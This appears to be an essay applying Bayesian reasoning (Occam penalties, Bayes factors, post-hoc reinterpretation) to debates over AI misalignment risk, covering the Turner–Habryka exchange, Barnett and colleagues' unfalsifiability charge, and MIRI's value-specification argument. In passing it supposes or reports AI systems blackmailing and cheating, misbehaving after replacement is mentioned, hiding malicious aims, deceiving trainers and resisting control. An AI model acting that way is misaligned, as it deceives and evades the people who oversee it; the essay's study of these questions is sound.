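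The bound doesn't help when every reading on the list has a tiny likelihood, because a third of that is smaller still. It also depends on how the readings are counted. Someone could list "45%", "50%" and "55%" as three readings instead of one. With five equal weights, the factor against the claim after the first ten audits would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 without any new evidence about the model.

### Choosing the reading after the result

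A defender who has seen the one case in ten might say that the claim meant a rate of 10% all along. That rate gives the result a probability of 0.387, which favors the claim over the rival by 1.2 to 1. If there had been three cases, the same defender could have said 30%. Some rate will always fit the result at least as well as the rival's fixed 5%, so if the rate is chosen afterward, no result can favor the rival.

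No single hypothesis could have made all those predictions, because their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If each of the eleven possible counts gets the probability that its best-fitting rate assigns it, the total is about 466%. Choosing only among the three original readings still gives 217%. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* proves that the total always exceeds 100% when there are at least two different candidates, and corrects for this with normalized maximum likelihood, which divides each best-fit probability by the total. For the three readings, the claim's likelihood becomes 0.315/2.17, or 0.145, and the factor against it is 2.2, close to the 2.3 from averaging. For a free choice of any rate, the claim's likelihood is 0.387/4.66, or 0.083, and the likelihood ratio is 3.8 to 1 against the claim instead of 1.2 to 1 in its favor.

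*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives the example of a coin flipped twenty times. If a woman sealed the exact sequence in an envelope beforehand, we should suspect the coin, provided she sealed only one envelope, not a million. A defender who chooses the reading of an argument after seeing the result has in effect sealed an envelope for every possible result and opened the one that matches.

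Bayesian methods do not by themselves prevent researchers from choosing a hypothesis to match the data. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who searches through jelly beans of every colour for one with a "significant" effect. If the researcher finds green and then tests green on the same data, the data have been used twice, and the same search would have turned up some colour in almost any data. Once the prior for a hypothesis is fixed, Bayes' rule uses only the probability of what actually happened, so the result is the same whether or not somebody chose the hypothesis to match the data. Schad and colleagues object to comparing best-fitting versions on these grounds, since these are products of the data rather than scientific hypotheses.

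The double use can be harder to notice in a formal method. In 1991 the statistician Murray Aitkin proposed averaging the likelihood over the parameter values that look plausible after seeing the data, instead of before. Bayesian Spectacles' *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past* recounts that several discussants objected at once. In the audit example, Aitkin's average raises the diffuse reading's likelihood from 0.091 to 0.276, because the one case in ten has already made most of the high rates that the reading allowed implausible. The factor against the diffuse reading drops from 3.5 to 1.1, which nearly eliminates the Occam penalty.

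There is still a case for revising after the fact. *good if make prior after data instead of before* accepts the objection for textbook problems but argues that in real ones a refusal to revise "often leads to tragedy", because real hypotheses come in far more varieties than "true" and "false". Suppose the audit logs show that the model misbehaved only after someone mentioned replacing it. It would be foolish to ignore that reading because nobody had listed it. But a defender who adds it should give it the weight it would have deserved beforehand, alongside all the readings that other logs would have suggested. With a weight of one in twenty and a likelihood of 0.387, it would add less than 0.02 to the average. If the reading is right, it can gain weight from the next set of audits, since it wasn't written to fit them.

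### Which side gains from which reading

One might expect critics to read a risk argument diffusely, which gives it a large penalty, and defenders to read it sharply, which gives it full credit. A dispute over precognition fits this pattern well. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show future events influencing people's present responses. In one of them, people recalled words better if they rehearsed them after the memory test. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, reanalysed the results with a default Bayesian test and called the evidence "weak to nonexistent". Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that the test assumed a 57% chance that the effect would be at least 0.8 standard deviations if precognition was real. Effects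 in psychology are usually between 0.2 and 0.3, and Bem's averaged 0.22.

Bem and colleagues used a narrower distribution, with a 90% chance that any effect was at most 0.5. For most single experiments, the narrow distribution gave a Bayes factor about three times as large as the wide one. Both analyses gave every experiment its own unknown effect size, so the critics' version was penalised for its breadth nine times, once per experiment. The product of the nine Bayes factors favoured precognition by 13,669 to 1 on the narrow distribution and counted against it by 1.6 to 1 on the wide one. The defenders chose their distribution after seeing the data, though they could cite earlier surveys of effect sizes to justify it. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, the critics had confirmed their conclusion with a robustness analysis. Bem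 and colleagues answer that the analysis tried only diffuse distributions. Even 13,669 to 1 would not have persuaded the critics, who had set the prior odds against precognition at about 10²⁰ to 1.

The audit example shows that the guess is only half right. A critic wants the claim to have a low likelihood, and a diffuse reading can lower it only so far. The diffuse reading gives each of the eleven possible counts a probability of 1/11, so no rival's likelihood can be more than 11 times higher. For the 5% rate, the ratio is at most 6.6, which occurs when there are no cases. A sharp reading that favors the wrong counts has no such limit. Reading the claim as a 50% rate makes the actual result 32 times less likely than it is under the 5% rate, and reading it as 90% makes the result 35 million times less likely. An unscrupulous critic would therefore do much better to attribute a bold prediction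 to the claim than to call it vague.

A defender wants a high likelihood, and a sharp reading helps only if the rate it predicts is close to the observed one. The audits found one case in ten, which the rival already predicted quite well, so even the best-fitting rate, 10%, beats it by only 1.2 to 1. Had there been three cases, which the rival predicts poorly, a 30% rate would have won by about 25 to 1 and the diffuse reading by 9 to 1. A defender who had publicly committed to 50% before the audits would want to switch to the diffuse reading, which makes one case in ten nine times more likely. So defenders sometimes have reason to be vague, and the same reading can help either side depending on the result.

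The trade-off also affects how much evidence a test can provide. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) compares two invented hypotheses about a pair of treatments for trauma. The vague one says only that one treatment succeeds less than half the time and the other more than half. The specific one puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. If 5 of 20 patients recover on one treatment and 15 of 20 on the other, the Bayes factor relative to a model that allows any rates is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and only 3.9 for the vague one. With just four patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis still gets a Bayes factor of 4.4, but this falls quickly towards zero as the results move away from the predicted rates.

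A defender can also avoid the risk by making the same predictions as the rival. The "same for now" reading does this exactly, so the Bayes factor is 1 for every possible result. An experiment on therapeutic touch, whose practitioners say they can feel a "human energy field", shows that predictions close to the rival's reduce the penalty. Emily Rosa held her hand over one of a practitioner's two hands, out of the practitioner's sight, and asked which hand it was. Practitioners were right 70 times out of 150, slightly worse than guessing. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* compares guessing with three versions of the claim that practitioners can do better than chance. The data favour guessing by 7 to 1 over a version that allows any success rate, by 26 to 1 over an optimistic version centred near 75%, and by only 5 to 1 over a cautious version, which says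 success rates are above one half but mostly close to it. The cautious version does best because its predictions differ least from those of guessing.

A reading that makes the same predictions as its rival can't lose to it on the evidence, but it can't gain either. When measurements can't separate the two laws for the falling object, Fowlie turns to the prior odds and points out that the extra term may still matter for later measurements. Similarly, a misalignment claim that implies nothing distinctive about current models may be right about stronger ones, but its holders would have to argue for it on other grounds.

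The same applies to the rival claim, alignment by default, whose 5% rate was assumed for the example. A defender of the misalignment claim could insist that a properly aligned model would commit serious misconduct in only one audit in a thousand. One case in ten audits then has a probability of just under 1% on alignment by default, and the result favors the misalignment claim by about 9 to 1, even on its diffuse reading.

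## Arguments that make no claim about present AI systems

In the audit example, no result could favor the rival reading over the "same for now" reading, because both gave every result the same probability. Some people who worry about AI hold a similar view: they expect today's models to behave well enough and the trouble to come from far stronger systems. In late 2023 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued about whether anyone can hold such a view without losing likelihood for it.

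### The exchange between Turner and Habryka

The argument took place in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a thread asking users for feedback on the site. Turner complained that people there rarely bet or make quantitative predictions about existential risk from AI. Habryka compared AI to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that seemed to thrive until it collapsed in 2022. Someone who distrusted FTX would still have expected it to look fine until the end, and Habryka likewise expects AI to "look pretty great until it explodes".

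Turner took this to mean that anything can happen before the explosion. He called that a vulnerability because such a theory loses probability to one that makes precise, correct predictions. This is the Occam penalty, and nobody in the thread disputed the mathematics.

Habryka answered that he and Turner would probably make the same predictions in the short term and so earn equal credit. He said the evidence that could separate their views would come later, when there is a decent chance that everyone is dead. He found this unfortunate but saw no conflict with Bayes' rule. If people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, he would count that in Turner's favour.

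A rough calculation supports him on the timing. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 50% chance within 20 years, spread evenly over that period, and another gives it no chance. On the first view, three years without a catastrophe have a probability of 92.5%, so they favour the second view by only 1.08 to 1. If the first person's estimate were 90%, three such years would still favour the second view by less than 1.2 to 1, while twenty would favour it by 10 to 1.

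Turner did not accept that their short-term predictions agreed. He said his view of future risk comes from the model he uses in ordinary AI research, so it makes many detailed predictions, and his estimate of how hard alignment will be changes from week to week. He then listed ideas popular on LessWrong that he thought had predicted the present badly. One was that human goals are very hard to specify. Another was some theorists' view that AI systems reasoning about their own future behaviour posed a deep unsolved problem. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model checks possible training examples against a written principle such as "Be nice", and developers train it on the examples that pass. Turner argued that anyone who took the theorists' worry seriously should have expected this to go poorly, but it went well.

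Turner also brought up steering vectors, which are fixed directions that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. He took their success as evidence that one can adjust a model's goals without wrecking its abilities. He recalled predicting such results in a conversation with Habryka, who had expected the opposite. If he remembered correctly, their views did differ on at least one thing they could check long before any catastrophe.

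Other participants thought that Turner had misread the original claim. Habryka had said that AI would look great, not that anything could happen. That is a fairly definite prediction, and he may have based it on something other than his theory of the risk. Another commenter objected to the scoring itself, arguing that someone with a theory of good moves in Go who also dabbles in chess should not lose confidence in the Go theory because a chess expert predicts chess moves better. On this view, the classic worries about AI concern the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most mental work, and whatever the worriers say about earlier systems is not part of the theory.

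### Three ways to score silence

An argument about future systems doesn't specify many of the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Turner's objection in effect spreads probability evenly over whatever the argument leaves out. Habryka fills in the missing probabilities using the best available model of the present. The commenter who made the Go comparison assigns no likelihood to the observations.

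Suppose five yes-or-no questions about current models have come up, and a rival theory gave each actual answer a probability of 0.8. If the risk argument gets 0.5 on each question, the factor against it is

$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.5^5} = \frac{0.328}{0.031} \approx 10.5$$

If the holders of an argument that makes no claim about present AI systems borrow the rival's predictions, both sides have a likelihood of 0.328 and the Bayes factor is 1. Not scoring the questions also leaves the odds unchanged. Adding a guesser who assigns 50% to every question helps distinguish the two approaches.

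| Treatment | Risk argument against the rival | Risk argument against the guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Even spreading | Loses by 10.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Borrowing | 1 to 1 | Wins by 10.5 to 1 |
| Not scoring | Odds unchanged | Odds unchanged |

The last row cannot describe three mutually exclusive hypotheses. If the risk argument's odds against both the rival and the guesser stayed fixed, the odds between those two would also stay fixed, but the observations favor the rival over the guesser by 10.5 to 1. Anyone who leaves observations unscored therefore has to ask two separate questions. One is whether the rival or the guesser better describes how present models behave, and the other is whether the risk argument is right about later systems. The Go comparison has the same structure, since a good theory of Go and a good theory of chess can both be true.

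### What even spreading charges for

When probability is spread evenly over the possible answers, the penalty grows with the number of questions the critic asks. With ten questions of the same kind, the factor is 110 to 1, and with twenty it is about 12,000 to 1. A critic could use the same method to discredit a forecast of the climate in 2100 by asking about twenty football matches.

The 0.5 also misstates what people who hold the argument expect. Someone who accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous would still give a popular chatbot far more than an even chance of answering a polite question politely. Spreading probability evenly is fair when an argument does address the subject and allows any result, as the "fifties" theory did with the price of walnuts. The claim that today's models are as likely to betray their users as to help them is about today's models, so it should lose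 likelihood when the models help.

### How much a claim about the future can borrow

If we assign an argument about future AI the likelihood of a successful theory of present systems, we can do the same for any other prediction about the future. For example, one could hypothesize that AI models will behave exactly as the most successful current theory predicts until the end of 2030, and will speak only in verse from then on. This hypothesis has the same likelihood on today's evidence as the theory itself, as does a version with any other ending, and no evidence from before 2031 can distinguish between them. People dismiss the verse hypothesis because nothing they know makes it plausible, which is a judgment about its prior probability.

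*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, describes two ideal reasoners who use different terms to describe the world. One uses Yudkowsky's terms, in which catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims is the simple default. The other uses those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The essay uses the two men as illustrations and doesn't claim that either reasons this way. Each reasoner gives a higher prior to hypotheses that take fewer bits to describe in its own terms. The history of AI so far fits both views, so the Bayes factor stays close to 1 and the posterior odds depend almost entirely on the priors.

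If catastrophe takes five fewer bits to describe than safety in one reasoner's language and five more in the other's, the first starts at odds of 32 to 1 for catastrophe and the second at 32 to 1 against it. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 97% and 3%, and another uneventful year barely changes either.

A commenter on the essay found this too pessimistic. The commenter argued that intelligent aliens who saw a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet could estimate the chance of extinction even if no meteor had ever hit them. Likewise, ordinary facts about algorithms and economics already contain enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to settle the question of AI risk. The author replied that astronomers agree on the physics, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about the mechanism itself. But the Bayes factor is 1 only if both sides predict the present equally well. The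 author defends that assumption by saying that successful models are modular, so each side can adopt the parts that work. Turner denies this, because he thinks the theory that predicts today's models well also has consequences for later ones.

One can put their disagreement into a marginal likelihood. Suppose that people who accept alignment by default give the successful theory of today's models a 90% chance of being right, and would otherwise guess at 50%. If people who accept the misalignment claim also give the theory 90%, they have borrowed all of it and the Bayes factor is 1. If they can give it only 50%, because it fits badly with their reasons for expecting misalignment, the two likelihoods are

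$$0.9 \times 0.328 + 0.1 \times 0.031 \approx 0.298$$

$$0.5 \times 0.328 + 0.5 \times 0.031 \approx 0.179$$

The factor against misalignment is then about 1.7, and more observations of the same kind would push it towards 1.8 but never past it. If the misalignment claim ruled out the successful theory altogether, its holders could only guess, and the factor would be about 9.5 and would keep growing with more observations. The factor therefore depends on how probable the successful theory would be if Habryka were right about the danger. For the verse hypothesis, that probability is 100% by construction, so the only reason to doubt the hypothesis is its prior. For a serious risk argument, estimating the probability requires checking whether any of the argument's steps conflicts with what makes the theory succeed.

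### What not scoring requires

The commenter who proposed leaving out present observations applied the rule to both sides, so even if the classic worries had predicted current models well, that should not count in their favour. On this view, people should judge the arguments on their merits, and arguments that look weak remain weak at least until AGI arrives and someone can check.

That position is consistent, but defenders of the risk case seldom keep to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, count the 2025 blackmail and cheating cases in favour of their theory, so a lack of such cases would have had to count against it. Turner made a related point in a later discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. If MIRI's researchers have grown more confident because of what they observed, then some other possible observation would have made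 them less confident. So either their view made predictions about these years, or their extra confidence did not come from evidence.

Leaving an argument unscored also requires a limit on its scope that people can check without looking at the result. In another LessWrong debate, a defender of the usual arguments said that when a new model shows none of the dangerous traits they describe, he takes this as evidence that the model isn't AGI, and sometimes that the whole line of research will not lead there. Critics instead take it as evidence against the arguments. His opponent worried that his reading rules out safe AGI by definition. The worry is justified if good behaviour is the only sign that a model is out of scope, because then no safe system could ever be in scope. But the defender had a separate reason for excluding language models, which was that he thought they mostly interpolate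 between examples they have seen. He could turn that into a checkable limit by naming a task that interpolation cannot solve and agreeing that any model that solves it is in scope, however it behaves.

A participant in the Turner thread came closer to such a limit. Asked when training on human feedback, the standard way of making chatbots behave, would stop working, he said he expected it to fail for opaque systems that act with a great deal of independence and understand their own situation well. He thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, was not very independent and had only a medium grasp of its situation. He also did not expect the failure to look like a chatbot stupidly following instructions to the letter. Once someone puts a number on "a great deal", critics could test his answer by measuring a system's independence before looking for betrayal.

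### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They ask that the forecast follow from a theory that has some evidence behind it, though they consider it unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence.

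Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet have consistently said that their theory was compatible with each new development. Barnett and colleagues think it makes no difference whether the two have been reinterpreting old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

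A Bayesian should give a reading adopted after the fact only the weight it would have had beforehand. Claims that always allowed any kind of chatbot incur an Occam penalty, while claims that never concerned chatbots may incur none. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory most naturally predicts that people would by now have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone. On that reading the theory is quite falsifiable and has done badly. They are therefore making two different criticisms, and a reader has to decide which one fits what Yudkowsky and Soares meant.

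In their best-known illustration, Barnett and colleagues compare the idea that friendly AI systems are hiding malicious aims with the idea that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Most people rightly ignore that possibility, but the cookies themselves are not evidence against it. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, every poisoner brings cookies, and one innocent coworker in ten does. The cookies then make poison about ten times more likely, but the chance of it is still only about one in 100,000. People eat the cookies because long experience of coworkers has given them a very low prior. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent systems, and the two sides disagree about the right prior for those.

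### Replies to the charge

When a reader shared the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical. In the commenter's view, the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until systems are very capable. They thought that if a person can work out how a system might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about models that can work it out too, even if current models cannot. They also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in the laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial, although the researchers only aim to show that the behaviour is possible.

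The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so no experiment is needed to check that step. But the premise about strange drives also covers models that exist now, so evidence about those models can strengthen or weaken the case for the conclusion.

Participants in a separate LessWrong discussion asked when, if ever, being unfalsifiable counts against a claim. One pointed out that if no observation can bear on a claim, none can bear on its denial, so unfalsifiability would count equally against both. Another was suspicious of high confidence in a claim that nobody can check in practice. This seems the better objection, and it applies equally to someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence built with current methods would be misaligned and to someone who is 95% sure that it would not.

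A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave the example of someone claiming, before the telescope, that other planets have moons. He argued that the lack of proof would have been no reason to disbelieve the claim, since it did not imply that people on Earth would have proof. The legitimate reason for doubt would have been a low prior. His critic replied that many other claims were equally plausible at the time, such as that the planets had vegetation, and that a person who picked the right one without evidence would simply have been lucky. Both are right, because a claim can deserve little belief even when the lack of proof does not count against it.

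### Predicting the end without the middle

Defenders of Yudkowsky often say that the final outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. A comment in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* gives the example of physicists, who could more easily predict that people would one day send a probe to the Moon than when they would do it, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. In an earlier discussion, Barnett had called this kind of answer a cop-out, because forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future. Others replied with cases in which the outcome is easier to predict. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when.

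The atom is a good example, and it also shows why an argument that predicts only the final outcome is suspicious. The half-life that makes decay within the hour nearly certain also gives the atom only a 3% chance of lasting five minutes. If it lasts that long, the evidence favours, by 32 to 1, a theory on which it is stable. One participant in that discussion illustrated the general point with an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky on the way.

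Some arguments predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds do, but he could not infer from this what machines would exist in the next ten years. Barnett was willing to accept this kind of reasoning for the claim that superintelligence is possible or could be dangerous, but not for the claim that catastrophe this century is more than 80% likely without a global pause. That much confidence requires an account of how the catastrophe happens, and such accounts usually imply something about the years before it.

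A hypothesis can also explicitly predict no early evidence. Suppose someone who expects misalignment splits their probability evenly between a late version, in which systems show no warning signs until it is too late, and an early version, in which each year independently has a 40% chance of passing without signs. Assume for simplicity that alignment by default makes such a quiet year certain. If misalignment is coming, the probability of one quiet year is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, so one such year counts against misalignment by about 1.4 to 1. Three quiet years count against it by 1.9 to 1, and no number of them can count by more than 2 to 1. After three quiet years, the late version's share of the remaining probability on misalignment has risen from 50% to 94%. Quiet years are evidence for the critics, but people who still expect misalignment will put more of their probability on the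 late version, which is harder to test.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* suggests that the two sides could agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million, and on whether that event would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. They have to agree on the direction because the same news can move their estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds many security holes in software, for example, one side might see a dangerous ability and the other a chance to repair the holes.

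Whether any event could test claims about superintelligence early enough to be useful depends on how AI systems become powerful. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period of systems that can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. If they are right, claims about superintelligence can be tested in stages. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp gap between systems too weak to threaten anyone and systems for which every safeguard must work the first time. Someone who agrees with them may be unable to name such an event, and the first observation that could prove them right may come too late to be useful.

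## What the older argument about specifying human values predicted

Turner's first example of an idea that had predicted the present badly was that human goals are very hard to specify. Researchers at MIRI argued this in essays, talks and papers, mostly between 2007 and 2017. These are still available, so if people can work out an argument's likelihood function from the original texts, they should be able to do it here. In his October 2023 LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett tried to establish what MIRI had claimed. This was two years before he and his colleagues called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied to the post, and the two sides never agreed.

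### The genie and the broom

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the device hurls her out. The wish did not specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky argues that a complete list of what a person cares about would be finite but long, an idea known as the complexity of value.

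Soares told a similar story in a 2017 talk, using a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. He explained that Mickey's goal for the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. MIRI usually imagined such a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An AI system that searches for the highest score may choose an outcome that sacrifices whatever the rule omits.

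GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did not behave like the broom. It gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words allowed something sillier. Whether MIRI should therefore have expected alignment to be easier depends on what the stories were supposed to show. There are three main candidates:

- The understanding reading: AI systems will not grasp what people value.
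- The specification reading: it will be hard to obtain an explicit function that judges outcomes about as people do.
- The caring reading: it will be hard to make an AI system care about human values, even if it understands them.

### Did MIRI deny that AI would understand people?

Barnett, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all reject the understanding reading as an account of what MIRI believed about superintelligence. Barnett said so in a disclaimer at the top of his post, but many people still thought he was defending that reading, and a year later he blamed his own careless wording. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of.

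The older texts support the view that an AI system could work out its designers' goals without adopting them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to people, who know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Soares quoted the abstract of his own paper on value learning, which makes the same point.

But GPT-4 was far from superintelligent, so these passages don't show what MIRI expected of a system like it. A commenter called gallabytes argued that Yudkowsky had expected AI to understand human concepts only after reaching superintelligence, or very slightly before. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another user's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Another commenter defended the remark as a claim about the number of years between the two achievements, which could still turn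 out to be right.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI. He denied that this surprise had much to do with alignment, because expecting a skill to arrive late is different from thinking that its arrival would solve the alignment problem. Barnett suspects the two are connected, because if MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, it would also have expected that understanding to come too late to help anyone specify goals.

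The texts give some support to a version of the understanding reading that includes a date, and GPT-4 is strong evidence against that version. That version forecasts when abilities will arrive, so someone could get the date wrong and still be right about the danger.

### Did MIRI say that a function would be hard to obtain?

On the specification reading, Barnett's main claim was that GPT-4 was on its way to providing an explicit function for human values, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get answers nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers. An explicit function would let developers look up the value of any outcome and use the answer in another program. He pointed out that a system might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, in which case its understanding would be of little use to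 its developers.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* cites several passages to show that MIRI had expected specifying human values to be hard. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why one should expect alignment to be difficult, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI system a flawed utility function. Soares wrote in the same year that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a process that learns what to value and in making sure the AI system really optimises the result.

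Barnett also went back to Bensinger's essay on the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which people often cite to support the caring reading. In the essay, the genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers gave it, but doesn't care that they meant something else. The story therefore depends on the programmers having written the wrong function, which is a failure of specification.

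Bensinger answered that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. He noted that the page on "value identification" at Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas, was a three-sentence stub. Barnett replied with a longer Arbital page, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It describes a desired function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and says this "probably solves the whole problem". It also says that by 2017 every formal proposal for a system to learn such a function had quickly failed.

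This is good evidence that MIRI treated specification as a real difficulty. How much GPT-4 counts against the claim depends on two details that the passages leave unclear.

One question is how developers were supposed to obtain a function that specifies human values. The 2017 agenda says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. It compares the problem to recognising cats in pictures, which a program can learn from examples although nobody can write down a rule for it, and suggests that AI systems could learn values in the same way. GPT-4 learned its judgements from examples, so it fits this passage well. Barnett says that the complexity of value mostly shows that AI has to learn human values, since programmers cannot write them down. His case is stronger when it rests on Soares's remark about extracting preferences,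 because that remark also covers learning.

The other detail is how good the function has to be. The standard on the Arbital page is human value "in all its glory", which may be far more than an ordinary person's moral judgement. Barnett considers that standard unreasonable, and he quotes Yudkowsky saying elsewhere that the difficulty is getting an AI system that won't kill everyone, even if its values are imperfect. Soares replied that the hard part is picking out concepts that remain worth pursuing when a superintelligence pursues them with all its power. He thinks ordinary people can't do this directly either, and that a question such as whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre doesn't test this ability.

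Barnett asked for something that people could do but AI models would not be able to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with the kind of indirect proposal that researchers made later, such as telling an AI system to work out what people would want if they knew more. He also said this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, so a surprising success would have been only weak evidence against his view.

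### Was caring the hard part all along?

Yudkowsky instead argued that complexity matters because developers have to instil human values in an AI system's preferences, and a complicated target is harder to instil than a simple one. He compared better prediction of human judgements to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect it to work.

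One commenter summarized the disagreement, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. It said that Yudkowsky thinks a complicated target is too small to hit by chance, while Barnett thinks the target is now easy to describe because a programmer can write a line of code that asks GPT what is good. Another participant objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short an instruction, and nobody thinks it would help. The reply was that a person on the telephone would be slower than the AI system and know less about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system. Barnett agreed that getting an AI system to care about the answers was still unsolved.

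Bensinger gave a reason to expect AI systems to understand human values more easily than they come to care about them. He said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a system that misunderstands people will make bad predictions about them, but a system with the wrong goals can predict as well as one with the right goals. A critic responded that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training as directly as they penalise false statements. Bensinger answered that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well because it has worked out that good behaviour serves that goal, and training would not weed out such a system.

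The caring reading is the hardest to connect to GPT-4, because nobody can observe caring directly. When Yudkowsky said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences and never about prediction, a commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Vojta Kovarik, who strongly endorses the caring reading, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but he took the claim to be about getting powerful systems to care robustly. He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, even without separate input and output filters.

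### Scoring GPT-4 under each reading

To see how much the choice matters, suppose someone in 2017 had to predict how a general-purpose assistant trained on human writing would turn out. It might judge outcomes badly or take requests too literally, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". It might judge outcomes well but often fail to do what users mean. Or it might judge well and usually do what they mean, as GPT-4 did. The rival view is that ordinary training on human writing tends to produce both good judgement and helpfulness. The numbers in this example are invented.

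| Reading | Bad judgement or literalism | Good judgement, often unhelpful | Good judgement, usually helpful | Factor against the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, for all AI short of superintelligence | 85% | 10% | 5% | 14 |
| Turner's reading of fragility | 45% | 45% | 10% | 7 |
| Specification, at an ordinary person's level | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Caring, for all AI systems | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.3 |
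| Caring, for very powerful systems only | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| Rival view | 10% | 20% | 70% | – |

The fifth row uses the rival's predictions for weaker systems, as Habryka did. Someone who holds both the view in that row and the specification reading, as Barnett thinks MIRI did, would use the third row, since only the specification claim implies anything about a system like GPT-4.

Turner's reading is sharper than Barnett's. He took the claim to be that specifying complex human goals so that a system does what people want is laborious and fragile. He thought this naturally predicts, though not with certainty, that getting GPT-4 to help people would be "intractably hard". He added that everyone would have counted constant misunderstandings as evidence of fragility, so GPT-4's success must count as evidence against it.

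The update may still be small. Suppose failure had a 30% chance under the fragility claim and a 10% chance under the rival. Failure would have favoured the fragility claim by 3 to 1, while success favours the rival by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Under the "powerful systems only" reading, failure would not have counted as evidence for the fragility claim.

Yudkowsky did report an update, but he based it on other features of the same technology. He called the rise of deep learning a huge update against success because its workings are so opaque. He made a small update towards success because language models might end up at the centre of advanced AI, and their thinking might then take place in sentences that people can read.

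Even a reader who accepts the specification reading may barely change their mind about alignment as a whole. Imagine that alignment is hard if either specification or caring is hard, that the two are independent, and that GPT-4 bears only on specification. A reader starts with a 70% probability that specification is hard and 80% that caring is hard. The probability that at least one of them is hard is

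$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$$

The factor of 3.5 lowers the probability that specification is hard from 70% to 40%, which leaves

$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.88$$

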